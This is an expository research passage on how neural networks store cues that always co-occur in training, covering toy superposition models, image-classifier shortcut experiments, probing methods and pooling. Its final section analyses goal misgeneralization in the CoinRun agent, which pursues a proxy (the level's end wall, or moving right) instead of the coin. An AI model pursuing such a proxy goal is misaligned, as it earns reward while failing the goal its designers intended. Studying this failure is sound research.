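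Larger models also tended to place co-occurring features at right angles. When a model represented two sets of ten features in the same ten dimensions, the features within each set were almost perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues call this a local almost-orthogonal basis. When only one set is active, its features barely interfere with one another, and the layer behaves as if it had no superposition.

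The researchers trained models on three pairs of features and varied p, the share of inputs that contain a given pair (1 − S in their notation). Merging became the best solution at higher p, when the features were less sparse, though the boundaries are approximate.

| Share of inputs containing a given pair | Lowest-loss arrangement |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.05 | No pair merged, with partners side by side in a hexagon |
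| 0.05 to 0.15 | One pair merged |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | Two pairs merged |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | All three pairs merged |
| Above 0.5 | Same solution as PCA |

If there is room, the model represents features that occur together at right angles. Otherwise, it places them in neighbouring directions or, failing that, merges them. It stores a merged pair as (a + b)/√2, where a and b are the strengths of the two features, and discards (a − b)/√2.

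Features can also start out merged and separate later in training. A model with two sets of three features and three hidden dimensions first learned a PCA-like solution, then moved to a better one in distinct steps. The features usually ended up forming an octahedron, with each one opposite a feature from the other set and at right angles to the other two in its own set. Stopping training early could leave the features merged, as with highly correlated cues in a linear network.

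### What a merger costs

Suppose a pair is active with probability p and its strengths are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The average of a² is p/3, and so is the average of b². The average of ab is p/4, because each strength averages 1/2 when the pair is active. For the sum and difference directions this gives

average of ((a + b)/√2)² = p/3 + p/4 = 7p/12

average of ((a − b)/√2)² = p/3 − p/4 = p/12

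The total is 8p/12, so a merger discards one eighth of it. If the layer has only one dimension for the pair, merging is a good choice. Keeping a and outputting zero for b would lose p/3, four times as much. Storing the features in opposite directions, with unit weights and no bias, would also lose p/3, because they partly cancel every time they appear.

The same arithmetic helps explain why mergers become more common as p rises. With two independent pairs in two dimensions, the model can put partners at right angles, merge each pair on its own axis, or put partners opposite each other. The table gives the expected loss of each arrangement with no biases and equally important features. The merged columns have length 1/√2, and the others have length 1.

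| Arrangement | Loss with independent strengths | Loss with identical values |
|---|---|---|
| Partners at right angles, each opposite a feature from the other pair | 2p²/3 | 2p²/3 |
| Each pair merged on its own axis | p/6 | 0 |
| Partners opposite each other | 2p/3 | 4p/3 |

The right-angled arrangement fails only when both pairs are active at once, which happens with probability p². When p = 0.05 and strengths are independent, its loss is 0.0017, compared with 0.0083 for merging and 0.033 for opposite partners. Merging has a lower loss than the right-angled arrangement once p exceeds 1/4. Trained models also adjust their biases and the lengths of their columns, so they may switch at a different value of p.

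When two cues always have identical values, merging them loses nothing at any p. A linear autoencoder provably merges such cues if the data vary in at least m directions. Prieto and colleagues recall that its best solution makes WᵀW the projection onto the m leading principal components. Let d be the vector with 1 for one cue, −1 for the other and 0 elsewhere. The data don't vary along d, so the projection sends d to zero. The squared distance between the two cues' columns of W is dᵀWᵀWd, which is therefore zero, so the columns are identical.

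If the layer has spare dimensions, the loss no longer determines how two cues that always have the same value are arranged. If their columns have equal length r and an angle θ between them, the model reconstructs both cues perfectly whenever r²(1 + cos θ) = 1, which is possible at any angle below 180 degrees. The squared weights sum to 2/(1 + cos θ), which is 2 at right angles and 1 when the cues are merged (θ = 0), so weight decay favours merging here, as it does in a network's first layer. When only one cue is present, with strength 1, the right-angled model outputs 1 for that cue and 0 for the other, whereas the merged model outputs 1/2 for both.

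In all of Elhage and colleagues' experiments with co-occurring sets, the cues' strengths varied independently, so the model was trained to reconstruct a varying difference between them. The experiments show that networks can separate cues that never appear apart, provided the strengths vary and the output has to reproduce both. They did not test cues with identical values, and the arithmetic above suggests that the same model would merge such cues whenever dimensions were scarce.

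Finding two features on one direction doesn't prove that they co-occurred in training. Shi and colleagues describe an exact calculation by Tom McGrath for two features, one hidden dimension and no bias. When both features are important and usually active, their weights can align, each near 1/√2, even though the features are independent. If both features are active in every input, the independent and co-occurring datasets are the same.

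### When interference helps

In the usual account of superposition, interference is noise, and a good arrangement keeps it small or makes it negative so that the ReLU removes it. Prieto and colleagues argue that this account is incomplete for realistic data, in which many features are correlated with many others. In such data, interference from a correlated feature can contribute to the correct output.

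A merged pair with identical values is the simplest example. Each column has squared length 1/2, so a feature of strength 1 contributes only 1/2 to its own output. Its partner contributes the other half. More generally, if all the variation in the data lies within m directions, a linear autoencoder reconstructs its inputs perfectly, and the interference on feature i is

(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)fᵢ

where fᵢ is the feature's strength. The interference is then proportional to the signal it adds to, and the researchers call it constructive.

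This solution needs much smaller weights. The squared weights of a projection onto m dimensions add up to exactly m. A model that relies on the ReLU to filter out interference needs columns of about unit length, so its squared weights add up to roughly d, the number of features it represents. With 10,000 features and 1,000 dimensions, the total is 1,000 for the projection and roughly 10,000 for the model that relies on the ReLU. Weight decay penalises this total, so it should push a model towards constructive interference if the data lie close to m dimensions. Otherwise, the smaller weights come with a larger reconstruction error.

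To test this on real correlations, Prieto and colleagues used WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They kept the 10,000 most frequent words after excluding common function words, and grouped the text into chunks of 20 lines or paragraphs. Each chunk became a list of 10,000 zeros and ones recording which words appeared in it. They call this setting Bag-of-Words Superposition because it ignores word order and counts. They trained the tied ReLU autoencoder from 2022, with all features weighted equally, on about 1.6 million chunks and used about 180,000 for validation.

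These correlations are imperfect, so many training inputs contain one word of a correlated pair without the other. No two words always occur together but at different strengths, because a word is either present or absent. Two words that appeared in exactly the same chunks would have identical values, and a linear autoencoder with a narrow layer would merge them.

### The effects of a narrow layer and weight decay

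Prieto and colleagues began with artificial data containing 12 features whose correlations run in a circle, like those of the months. They trained linear and ReLU autoencoders with hidden layers of different widths. With fewer than six hidden dimensions, the ReLU model matched the linear one and arranged the 12 feature directions according to the circular correlations. From six to ten dimensions, it arranged the features in pairs pointing in opposite directions and used the ReLU to filter interference. At 12 dimensions, it gave each feature its own perpendicular direction, and the circle disappeared from the weights.

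The text models followed a similar pattern. With 200 dimensions, the word directions formed clear clusters of related words, such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions, but clear ones reappeared when the researchers added weight decay. They judged the clusters from flat maps of the directions. Such maps can distort distances, but three mapping methods produced similar clusters.

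Both mechanisms can operate in one model. In a model with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder recovered each of the 522 most frequent words with an explained variance (R²) of at least 0.5. For another 4,073 words, only a non-linear decoder reached that threshold.

The autoencoder's output for "Beatles" depended on both the word and its context. Reconstructions of "Beatles" and the band members' surnames had an R² above 0.5 on validation text, but near zero when the input contained only the word being reconstructed. In 81 per cent of the validation chunks that contained "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction. When similar context appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU kept the output low.

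The same could be true of a coin. Even if a layer represents the coin with its own direction, and coins can be detected accurately from that layer throughout training, the layer might still respond weakly to a coin that appears without its usual wall.

A model can arrange directions sensibly without storing each feature accurately. Words with an R² below 0.3 still formed meaningful clusters. In the 200-dimensional model, medical, astronomical, chemical and biological terms occupied separate parts of a science cluster, although the model could reconstruct many of them only partially. The researchers' explanation is that a narrow model projects rare words onto directions they share with correlated words, so a word's position reflects the words it usually occurs with more than the word itself.

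### Months in a circle

Language models often represent the months as a circle, with neighbouring months close together. In WikiText, January appears with February and December more often than with August. When Prieto and colleagues applied PCA to the month columns of the data, the first two components arranged the months in order around a circle. The months' directions in a trained ReLU autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions formed the same circle. The directions for "Christmas" and "summer" pointed towards the months they tend to appear with, so "December" in a chunk of text raised the output for "Christmas". When all the months were present, their contributions nearly cancelled.

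No two months' directions were at right angles, but a linear decoder still recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, so they were not merged.

This contrasts with the 2022 experiments on correlated pairs, which Prieto and colleagues criticize because every principal component carried substantial variance. A model that kept only some components therefore had to put correlated partners on indistinguishable points. In text, however, many correlated features share a few strong components, and a model can keep those components while giving each feature a different position.

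The two members of an artificial pair have the same variance and the same correlation with every other feature, so the pair's leading component weights them equally and gives them one direction. January and February are strongly correlated, but their correlations with March and August differ, so the leading components give them different coordinates. A coin and a wall with identical values are like the artificial pair. They have exactly the same correlation with everything else, so they can't be told apart by their correlations.

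Features can have related directions without appearing together. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observe that how often two months co-occur depends only on the time between them. They prove that this symmetry makes word-embedding models, which assign one vector to each word, arrange the months in a circle. When they removed every sentence in which two months co-occur, the circle persisted at moderate embedding dimensions. They attribute this to an underlying variable, such as the time of year, that also controls which other words each month appears with, so the remaining sentences still contain that information.

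*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the mathematics from shifts along a scale to other symmetries. For major and minor chords, transposition and inversion symmetries lead to the circle of fifths in learned chord embeddings. In both studies the geometry depends on the whole pattern of co-occurrence, so the closeness of two directions is weak evidence of whether those two features always appeared together.

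### Spectral theory and merged features

Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, look for a general description of these arrangements. They use a measure from Elhage and colleagues of how much of a dimension each feature occupies:

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The sum runs over all features, including i. A feature at right angles to all others has Dᵢ = 1, and two features of equal length in opposite directions have Dᵢ = 1/2 each. In 3,200 training runs with 1,024 features, hidden layers of 16 to 512 dimensions and a wide range of sparsities, the values of Dᵢ added up to approximately m, which means the models used nearly all their hidden dimensions.

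Ivanov and colleagues deduce from exact equality that each feature direction must lie in a single eigenspace of the matrix F = WWᵀ, a set of directions that F stretches by the same factor. Different eigenspaces are at right angles, so features interfere only with others in their own eigenspace. This explains the triangles, pentagons and other separate shapes in the 2022 models.

Their experiments used independently active features, so they don't show which arrangement training selects for co-occurring ones. The theorem concerns only W and makes no assumption about the data, so it also applies to merged features, but it doesn't single them out. Two columns of length 1/√2 in the same direction have Dᵢ = 1/2 each, as do two columns in opposite directions. Their contributions to F are also identical if the lengths are equal, because w and −w give the same product wwᵀ. Neither measure therefore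 distinguishes a merger from an opposite pair, although a merger loses the difference between the features and an opposite pair loses their sum. The matrix WᵀW does distinguish them, since the dot product of the two columns is positive in a merger and negative in an opposite pair.

### From reconstruction to classification

An autoencoder has to output the strengths of both cues, so its loss rises if it discards the difference between them. A classifier may not need that difference. For example, a network could be trained to report only whether the pair with independent strengths is present. The sum a + b is above zero exactly when the pair is present, so a layer that stores only the sum loses nothing relevant to the answer. Merging the cues added p/12 to the autoencoder's loss, but it adds nothing to the classifier's loss at any level of sparsity, even if the layer has plenty of unused dimensions.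 The right angles in the toy models are therefore no reason to expect right angles in a classifier trained on the same inputs.

A classifier may still represent the cues separately, because random starting weights and convolutional filters can keep them apart even when the task doesn't require it. But that separation would have a different cause from the separation in the toy models.

Tied weights also make the toy-model results harder to apply to other networks. The toy model's encoder and decoder share a column of weights for each feature, so an output error for one feature directly changes the direction that encodes it. Most classifiers and agents have separate weights in each layer, and gradient descent does not change the difference between the first-layer weights of cues that always have identical values. Ivanov and colleagues say their toy results are so clean mainly because the model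 is an autoencoder, and Prieto and colleagues leave models with untied weights to future work.

Prieto and colleagues found word clusters and a circle of months in a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. At each position in a text, the network had to list every word that had appeared so far. A transformer is a more realistic architecture, but the task is still to reconstruct a bag of words, meaning the words without their order.

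Two of their other experiments used tasks other than reconstruction. In one, a network received pairs of large US cities and had to predict which of eight compass directions led from one to the other. Each pair appeared only once, so no two cities were correlated in the data, but the network still learned a map. A linear probe trained on some of the cities predicted the coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.98. Accuracy fell from 97.9 to 93.2 per cent when the researchers kept only the embedding directions for the coordinates, and to 22.4 per cent when they removed those directions instead. Similarly, a network that learned to add numbers modulo 113, where sums wrap round as on a clock, arranged the numbers in circles because sines and cosines were useful for the addition.

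In these networks, the required answers determined the geometry, and co-occurrence did not contribute. For a coin and a wall, the corresponding question is whether any training answer depends on the difference between them. If the agent needs the coin's exact position to time a jump, for example, the network must preserve that position in some form, even if the wall is always nearby. But if every answer depends only on both being present, nothing in the task itself requires the network to preserve the difference.

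## What image classifiers keep of two equally predictive cues

If every triangle in a classifier's training images is red and every trapezoid is orange, colour and shape predict the label equally well, and the loss doesn't determine which of them the network's layers keep. A layer could merge the two cues, keep both, or keep one and suppress the other, so that a probe recovers less about the suppressed cue after training than before.

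Testing on images that break the pairing can distinguish these outcomes. A layer that fully merged the cues would give the same activation to a red trapezoid and an orange triangle. A decoder, or probe, would therefore name the same colour for both and get at least one wrong. Seven colours and seven shapes make 49 combinations, of which seven match the training pairs and the other 42 form 21 couples like this one. The decoder could be right about all seven matching combinations but only one in each couple, so it could get at most 28 right, or 57 per cent of a balanced set. The same limit applies to decoding shape.

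| What the layer does | Decoding accuracy on images that combine colours and shapes freely |
|---|---|
| Merges the cues | At most 57 per cent for either cue |
| Keeps both | At least as high as in an untrained copy of the network, for both cues |
| Keeps one and suppresses the other | High for one cue, and lower than in an untrained copy for the other |

### The Trifeature experiments

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, ran the controlled experiment that much later work responds to. Each image in their Trifeature dataset shows an object in one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, placed at random and tilted by up to 45 degrees. The full set has 100 versions of every combination, or 100,000 images. To make two cues redundant, they drew 4,900 training images with seven values of each cue, in which each shape always had its own colour, or its own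 texture. The third property varied independently and did not help to predict the label.

They trained two convolutional classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on these images, then froze the weights and trained linear decoders to read each cue from the upper layers. One cue was always much easier to decode than the other. When colour and shape matched, decoders read colour almost perfectly from AlexNet, but shape considerably less well. When shape and texture matched, decoders read shape better than texture. The order was the same in ResNet-50.

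The same order appeared in untrained networks with random weights. Decoders identified colour most accurately, then shape, then texture, and they identified colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer. An experimenter could therefore have predicted the winning cue before training.

Training also removed some information about the losing cue. After AlexNet trained on matched colour and shape, shape was less decodable from its last convolutional layer and first fully connected layer than it had been with random weights. When texture was matched with shape, the decodability of texture fell below its untrained level in the last convolutional layer. In ResNet-50, the decodability of shape fell below its untrained level in the layer after the final average pooling. The losing cue was often still partly decodable.

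Colour decoding was nearly perfect, far above the 57 per cent limit, so AlexNet had not fully merged colour with shape. These results support the suppression explanation.

Gradient starvation can explain why a network learns little about shape once colour gives the right answers, but not why a trained network contains less information about shape than a randomly initialised one. Hermann and Lampinen found a similar decline for properties irrelevant to the label, such as texture in a network trained to name colours. Training thus seems to reduce information about an unused redundant cue much as it does for an irrelevant one. Weight decay, which they used throughout, may contribute by shrinking weights that the error gradient no longer restores, but they did not test what causes the decline.

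Training doesn't always suppress the second cue when the two are strongly correlated. In another experiment, one cue predicted the label perfectly and another matched the label in 90 per cent of images. After training, the less reliable cue was slightly easier to decode than in the untrained network. At lower correlations, training generally left it unchanged or suppressed it.

Linear decoders can miss a cue that a layer stores in a non-linear form. Hermann and Lampinen checked for this in a task without images. They gave a five-layer network 32 binary inputs. Half of the inputs carried an easy cue that a single linear layer can extract, and the other half carried a hard cue, the XOR of two inputs, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The hard cue matched the label in 90 per cent of examples, but the network preferred the easy cue even when that cue matched in only 80 per cent. Decoders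 with a hidden layer of 64 units recovered the suppressed XOR cue hardly better than linear decoders.

Decoders could still read single inputs from this network with about 80 per cent accuracy. If the errors on two inputs are independent, combining the decoded inputs gives the correct XOR only 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A network can therefore keep partial information about the inputs that make up a cue while losing most of the information about the cue itself. However, this task used imperfect correlations. The image experiments also had no such check, so AlexNet may have stored more about shape than a linear decoder could find.

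### Why the decoder's training images matter

Hermann and Lampinen trained and validated every decoder on images in which the cues were uncorrelated, according to their paper's appendix. A shape decoder trained on images in which shape and colour always matched could have scored perfectly by detecting colour, like the coin probe that detects only the wall.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, show how large this effect can be. They drew handwritten digits with textured strokes and passed them through ten fixed representations, including raw pixels, two random networks and several large pretrained encoders. They then trained linear probes to identify the digit, varying only how often texture matched digit in the training images. They tested all the probes on the same images, in which texture and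 digit indicated different classes. When texture had matched digit at the chance rate of 10 per cent in training, the probes identified the digit correctly in 58.9 per cent of test images. When texture had always matched, they did so in 0.5 per cent and gave the texture's class in 97.5 per cent. The representations were identical in both conditions, so they contained the same information about the digit.

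Whether a probe's training images suit the question can also matter when no cue predicts another perfectly. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) examines how networks represent which side of a border belongs to an object. Probes trained on natural photographs made poor use of convexity, symmetry and parallel edges. Probes trained on images that isolated those cues read them much better from the same networks. A low score from a probe trained on ordinary images may therefore reflect which cues the probe learned to use rather than which cues the network stores.

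### Tests of use and tests of storage

Many experiments on redundant cues measure only the network's answers. Wolnitza and Dellen (2019), in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, made black-and-white images of 30 by 30 pixels in three classes. One cue was a scatter of 27 pixels, either spread evenly or gathered in the centre or in a corner. The other was a set of three randomly placed symbols, each a plus sign or a cross. Either cue alone identified the class. They trained fully connected networks on images with both cues, then tested them on each cue separately.

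A network with one hidden layer of 100 units, trained on images with both cues, was 97.5 per cent accurate on such images, 96.2 per cent accurate on the pattern alone and 33.3 per cent accurate on the symbols alone, which is chance. The same kind of network could learn the symbols, reaching 100 per cent when it trained on them alone. That took about 849 passes through the data, whereas training on both cues converged after about 46. When Wolnitza and Dellen broke the pairing by giving 23 per cent of the training images a pattern from the wrong class, accuracy on symbols alone rose to 85 per cent.

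Like the test with brightened dogs and darkened cats, these results show which cue controlled the answers, but not what the hidden layer stored. Also, the randomly placed symbols spread their pixels over the whole image, so a network that had learned only the pattern might assign every test image to the evenly spread class. It would then score 33 per cent even if the symbols had a weak influence on its output.

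When a network follows one cue on every image, a test that puts cues in conflict cannot show how well it represents the others. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained three kinds of network on pictures of simple objects whose colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label perfectly. They then tested the networks on every combination of the cues. A fully connected network and a vision transformer followed colour almost without exception, and scored 33.3 per cent on the other cues. Scimeca and colleagues prove that a network that always follows colour must get this score. If all combinations of three classes are equally common, its answers agree with shape on exactly a third of the images, however well its layers represent shape. When the researchers removed colour from the predictive cues, the networks followed size instead.

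Even as a measure of use, a conflict test is incomplete, because it shows which cue determines the network's answer when the two disagree but not how much the network relies on each. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) makes this distinction. Conflict tests had led researchers to the well-known conclusion that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, are biased towards texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) instead weakened one type of cue at a time, measured the loss of accuracy, and found that the networks relied mainly on local shape.

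Whether a network uses a cue depends on the other cues available. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) reports an experiment with pictures made of two stacked images, both of which predicted the label perfectly. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on these pictures and then blanked out the top image. With the same bottom image in both cases, accuracy stayed above 98 per cent when the top image was the harder cue and fell to about 50 per cent (chance) when it was the easier one.

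### When a network stores a cue it does not use

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested both which cues a network uses and which it stores. They trained a ResNet-20 from random weights on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and one of two classes that were harder to tell apart in the bottom half. The bottom classes were the digits 7 and 9, coats and dresses, or cars and trucks. When each top digit always appeared with the same bottom class in training, the network classified images entirely by the top digit, and its accuracy on the worst-performing combination of halves was zero.

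The researchers then trained a linear decoder on the last convolutional layer's features, using held-out images in which all combinations of top and bottom were equally common. The decoder recovered the bottom cue well for digits and clothing, but not for vehicles. Judging by accuracy alone, the networks appear to have kept both cues in the first two cases.

Their control experiment changes that conclusion for clothing. They trained other networks on the top digits only, then fitted a linear decoder for the bottom cue, which these networks had never seen in training. The decoders reached 92.5 per cent for the digits 7 and 9, 92.1 per cent for clothing and 61.4 per cent for vehicles. Training on both halves in perfect agreement clearly improved decoding of the unused cue only for the digits, to about 99 per cent. The results for clothing and vehicles were about the same as in the control.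 For clothing, features learned for telling 0 from 1 were therefore enough to explain the result.

When top and bottom disagreed in only 1 or 5 per cent of the training images, however, Kirichenko and colleagues could decode the harder cue almost as well as from a network trained on that cue alone, and better than from the control in all three datasets. Like Vasudeva and colleagues' recovery of vehicle information, this result doesn't carry over to perfect co-occurrence.

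Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer an account that fits this difference. They treat learning as compression, which minimises the combined length of a description of the model and a description of the labels given the model's predictions. A network should adopt a complex cue only when better predictions shorten the description of the labels by more than the cue lengthens the description of the model. If 1 per cent of examples are exceptions to the easier cue, the reduction grows with the number of examples and eventually exceeds the added length. If the easier cue already predicts every label, the complex one brings no reduction, and more data of the same kind can't change that.

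Hermann and Lampinen's results are compatible with those of Kirichenko and colleagues. When two cues always occur together in training, the harder cue can become less readable than in an untrained network in some layers, and stay readable or even become more readable in others. The effect depends on the pair of cues, the layer and the network. But the two studies used different baselines, and a network trained on another task is a more demanding baseline than a network with random weights.

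### Easy cues take up more of a layer

A cue can be hard to see in a layer's activations even if the network has learned it perfectly. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a four-layer network on 32 binary inputs to give two separate answers. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd. The two were statistically independent. For each feature f they measured the share of the variance in the activations h(x) that a linear regression on the feature's value explains,

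R² = 1 − E‖W f(x) − h(x)‖² / E‖h(x)‖²

where h(x) has its mean subtracted, W is the best-fitting linear map, and E is an average over test inputs. The network reached perfect test accuracy on both features, but the easy one explained far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. Its share kept growing long after the network had mastered it, fastest while the hard feature was improving.

The network learns the easy feature first, so the gap could come from learning order alone. Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on one feature until they had learned it, then added the other. Starting with the easy feature changed little, while starting with the hard feature narrowed the gap but left the easy feature dominant. A hard feature can also be computed in several ways, which spreads its variance over several patterns of activity. When the researchers counted every pattern of the hard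 feature's four inputs, the gap disappeared, and in some cases slightly reversed, in networks that had learned the hard feature first, but it remained large in networks that had learned both features together. Learning order and the variety of possible encodings therefore appear to explain the gap together.

The hard feature mattered despite its low variance. For each feature, the researchers computed the average difference in activation between inputs with and without it, then added or subtracted multiples of that difference. Editing one feature this way flipped the network's answer for it on every test input and left the answer for the other unchanged, unless the edit to the hard feature was extremely large. The features were therefore causally separate. But when the researchers kept only the layer's two strongest principal components, the network's answers stayed perfect for the easy feature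 and fell to chance for the hard one. Recovering the hard feature took at least four components. An analyst who looked only at the main components would have concluded that the network had suppressed it.

This experiment shows that a feature's weak trace in a plot or a variance measure is poor evidence that the network has suppressed that feature. It doesn't show that networks keep redundant cues apart. The features varied independently and each had its own output, so the task required the network to store both. The easier feature also doesn't always take up more variance. When networks were trained to output the colour, texture and shape of single objects, colour took up more variance in plain convolutional networks, but shape took up more in ResNets, although they had learned colour first.

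### How average pooling can mix cues

Two cues in different parts of an image activate different positions in a convolutional layer. Many classifiers then apply global average pooling, which replaces each channel (the output of one filter at all positions) with its average. If a channel's activation is a at the first cue's position, b at the second's, and zero at the other n − 2 positions, its average is (a + b)/n. Pooling therefore preserves the sum of the two activations but loses their separate values.

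Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, measured this mixing in a ResNet-18 trained on stacked pictures, with one of ten handwritten digits above one of ten kinds of object from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The label was the object. Their Core Effect Percentage compares how much each half of the picture matters:

CEP = average of E_object / (E_object + E_digit) × 100%

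E_object is the total absolute change in the output, or in an internal activation, when the experimenters replace the object with one from another picture and keep the digit. E_digit is the change when they replace the digit instead. A score near 100 per cent means only the object matters, and a score near zero means only the digit does.

Whole channels in the last convolutional layer scored around 50 per cent. Single positions within those channels mostly scored close to 0 or 100, so the cues shared channels but not positions. After average pooling, most units responded to both halves of the picture. Chew and Wang then retrained parts of the network on 1,000 pictures in which digit and object were unrelated, to try to make the network rely on the object.

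| Network | CEP of the predictions |
|---|---|
| Original training | 69.9 |
| Last layer retrained | 81.6 |
| Extra fully connected layer added and trained | 83.0 |
| Last convolutional layer retrained as well | 85.7 |
| Average pooling replaced by attention | 95.2 |
| Trained from the start on unrelated digits and objects | 95.6 |

The attention module weights each position based on the picture's content, so it can exclude the digit before combining positions. When the researchers trained it to identify the digit instead, the score fell to 6.1, which confirms that both cues were available before pooling.

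Features that are entangled, as Chew and Wang call the pooled ones, can still keep the cues separate. For example, two pooled units with activations a + b and a − b each depend equally on both cues and score 50 per cent, yet the cues have perpendicular directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a linear readout recovers both. In a layer where activations add, pooling puts the two cues on one direction only if every channel responds to them in the same proportion. The gain from retraining the last layer, from 69.9 to 81.6, is evidence against a full merger, since no new readout could favour the object if both cues had the same effect on every unit. The further gain from attention suggests that pooling made the cues harder to separate, although 1,000 pictures may also have been too few to find the best readout.

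The training correlation was 95 per cent. Each object appeared with its usual digit in 4,180 pictures and with each of the other nine digits in 24, for a total of 2,160 exceptions. The experiment therefore identifies a place where cues can mix, but it does not measure how much of the harder cue a network would keep without exceptions. Attention also depends on the cues having different positions. On coloured digits, where colour and shape cover the same pixels, attention did no better than retraining the last layer.

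A readout that pools all positions loses similar information from large pretrained encoders. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) tests whether probes can identify which property belongs to which place in an image, using three encoders trained on images with text (SigLIP, CLIP and SigLIP 2). Probes on pooled features got at most 8.7 per cent of paired test images right (chance was 2.8 per cent), while probes that read from the relevant location got 93.5 to 99.2 per cent right. Non-linear probes on the pooled features did not reach this accuracy.

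### Transformers and newer networks

AlexNet dates from 2012 and ResNet-50 from 2015, so the Trifeature results describe an older generation of classifiers. More recent experiments have found that transformers also prefer easy cues, but the strength of this preference varies widely. Park and colleagues trained two very small networks on images in which digit and texture always matched. On images where the two conflicted, the convolutional network named the digit correctly 3 per cent of the time, and the network that used attention between patches did so 48 per cent of the time. In their simpler task with four shapes and four textures, a small vision transformer followed texture about as strongly as a convolutional network did.

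Larger networks and more data don't reliably overcome the preference for easy cues. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, compared transformers with plain fully connected networks on strings of bits, where each cue was the parity of an unknown subset of its bits. Longer strings made a cue harder to learn. The transformers did better with unreliable cues but worse with hard ones, despite having about 35 times as many parameters. In one test, five easy cues each matched the label 60 per cent of the time and a hard cue always matched it. With 8,000 examples, both kinds of network fitted the training data almost perfectly, but they usually failed to learn the hard cue when it was ten bits or longer. A constant supply of new examples helped the fully connected network but often made the transformer worse. Only the hard cue was fully reliable, so the cues were not redundant, and the test shows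 that a network can neglect a cue even when learning it would make its predictions more accurate.

The transformer experiments by Scimeca, Park, Paren and their colleagues measured the models' answers. None decoded the losing cue from a transformer trained on perfectly matched cues, so it is still unknown whether such a network suppresses that cue, as AlexNet did, or stores it without using it.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) examines a larger vision transformer trained on ImageNet, a set of natural photographs in which cues are paired more loosely. It describes features for things often seen with a labelled object, such as a bird feeder with a hummingbird, eucalyptus with a koala or a tennis court with a racket. The researchers found these features separately within the network's computation for each class, and could remove one without deleting the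 others. This supports the view that a network can keep both cues when they usually occur together. But hummingbirds also appear without feeders, and training on those photographs favours keeping the two apart.

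## What game-playing agents store when the goal and its proxy coincide

Reinforcement learning makes an agent more likely to repeat actions that led to reward, but no label identifies the object that earned the reward. If another cue always accompanies that object, the agent can earn just as much reward by pursuing the cue, which serves as a proxy for the goal. Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization for what can happen when the goal and proxy no longer occur together. The agent still jumps gaps and avoids enemies but earns little reward, apparently because it pursues the proxy.

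### The agent that runs past the coin

The CoinRun agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels. The levels were program-generated and varied widely in layout, but the coin was always at the far end, beside a wall. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, agents missed far fewer moved coins in the later test, and randomizing more levels reduced the misses further. The network could therefore learn to pursue coins, but in the original levels it earned the same reward by heading for the far end.

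An agent that runs to the end of every level will hit some moved coins by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) estimated how many. Their standard agent reached the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 test levels. A script that only moved right, cycling randomly between running, jumping and moving down, reached it in 55.50 per cent. The gap of 3.63 points is unlikely to be due to chance over so many levels, but the trained agent was also better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends, which may account for all of it. The researchers saw the agent jump up and down against the right-hand wall while the coin was visible behind it.

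Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would run into an invisible coin. Their agent ran into the coin more often than that, so it may be weakly attracted to coins.

The agent's network has two outputs on top of shared convolutional layers. The actor chooses the next action, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. On 950 images from different stages of levels, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor kept moving right and went through it all 114 times. The two outputs had therefore learned different proxies, the wall for the critic and moving right for the actor.

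### What the behaviour leaves open

These results are evidence against a complete merger of coin and wall. If a layer merged them, a coin halfway through a level would raise the critic's estimate as much as the end wall does. The critic responded very differently to the two, although the comparison is rough because the scenes also differ in other ways.

The network may still not represent the coin at all, may represent it without either output using it, or may have a feature that responds to a coin only when a wall is nearby. Distinguishing these possibilities requires looking at activations. Training may also have made the coin less decodable than it was in the untrained network, as sometimes happens to the harder cue in image classifiers.

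### Looking for the coin inside the network

The first attempt used tools from *Understanding RL Vision*, a 2020 paper in which Jacob Hilton and colleagues studied an agent trained on ordinary CoinRun. One tool, attribution, estimates how much each part of the image raises or lowers an output, here the critic's estimate. Another finds important directions in a layer's activations and collects the images that activate each direction most strongly.

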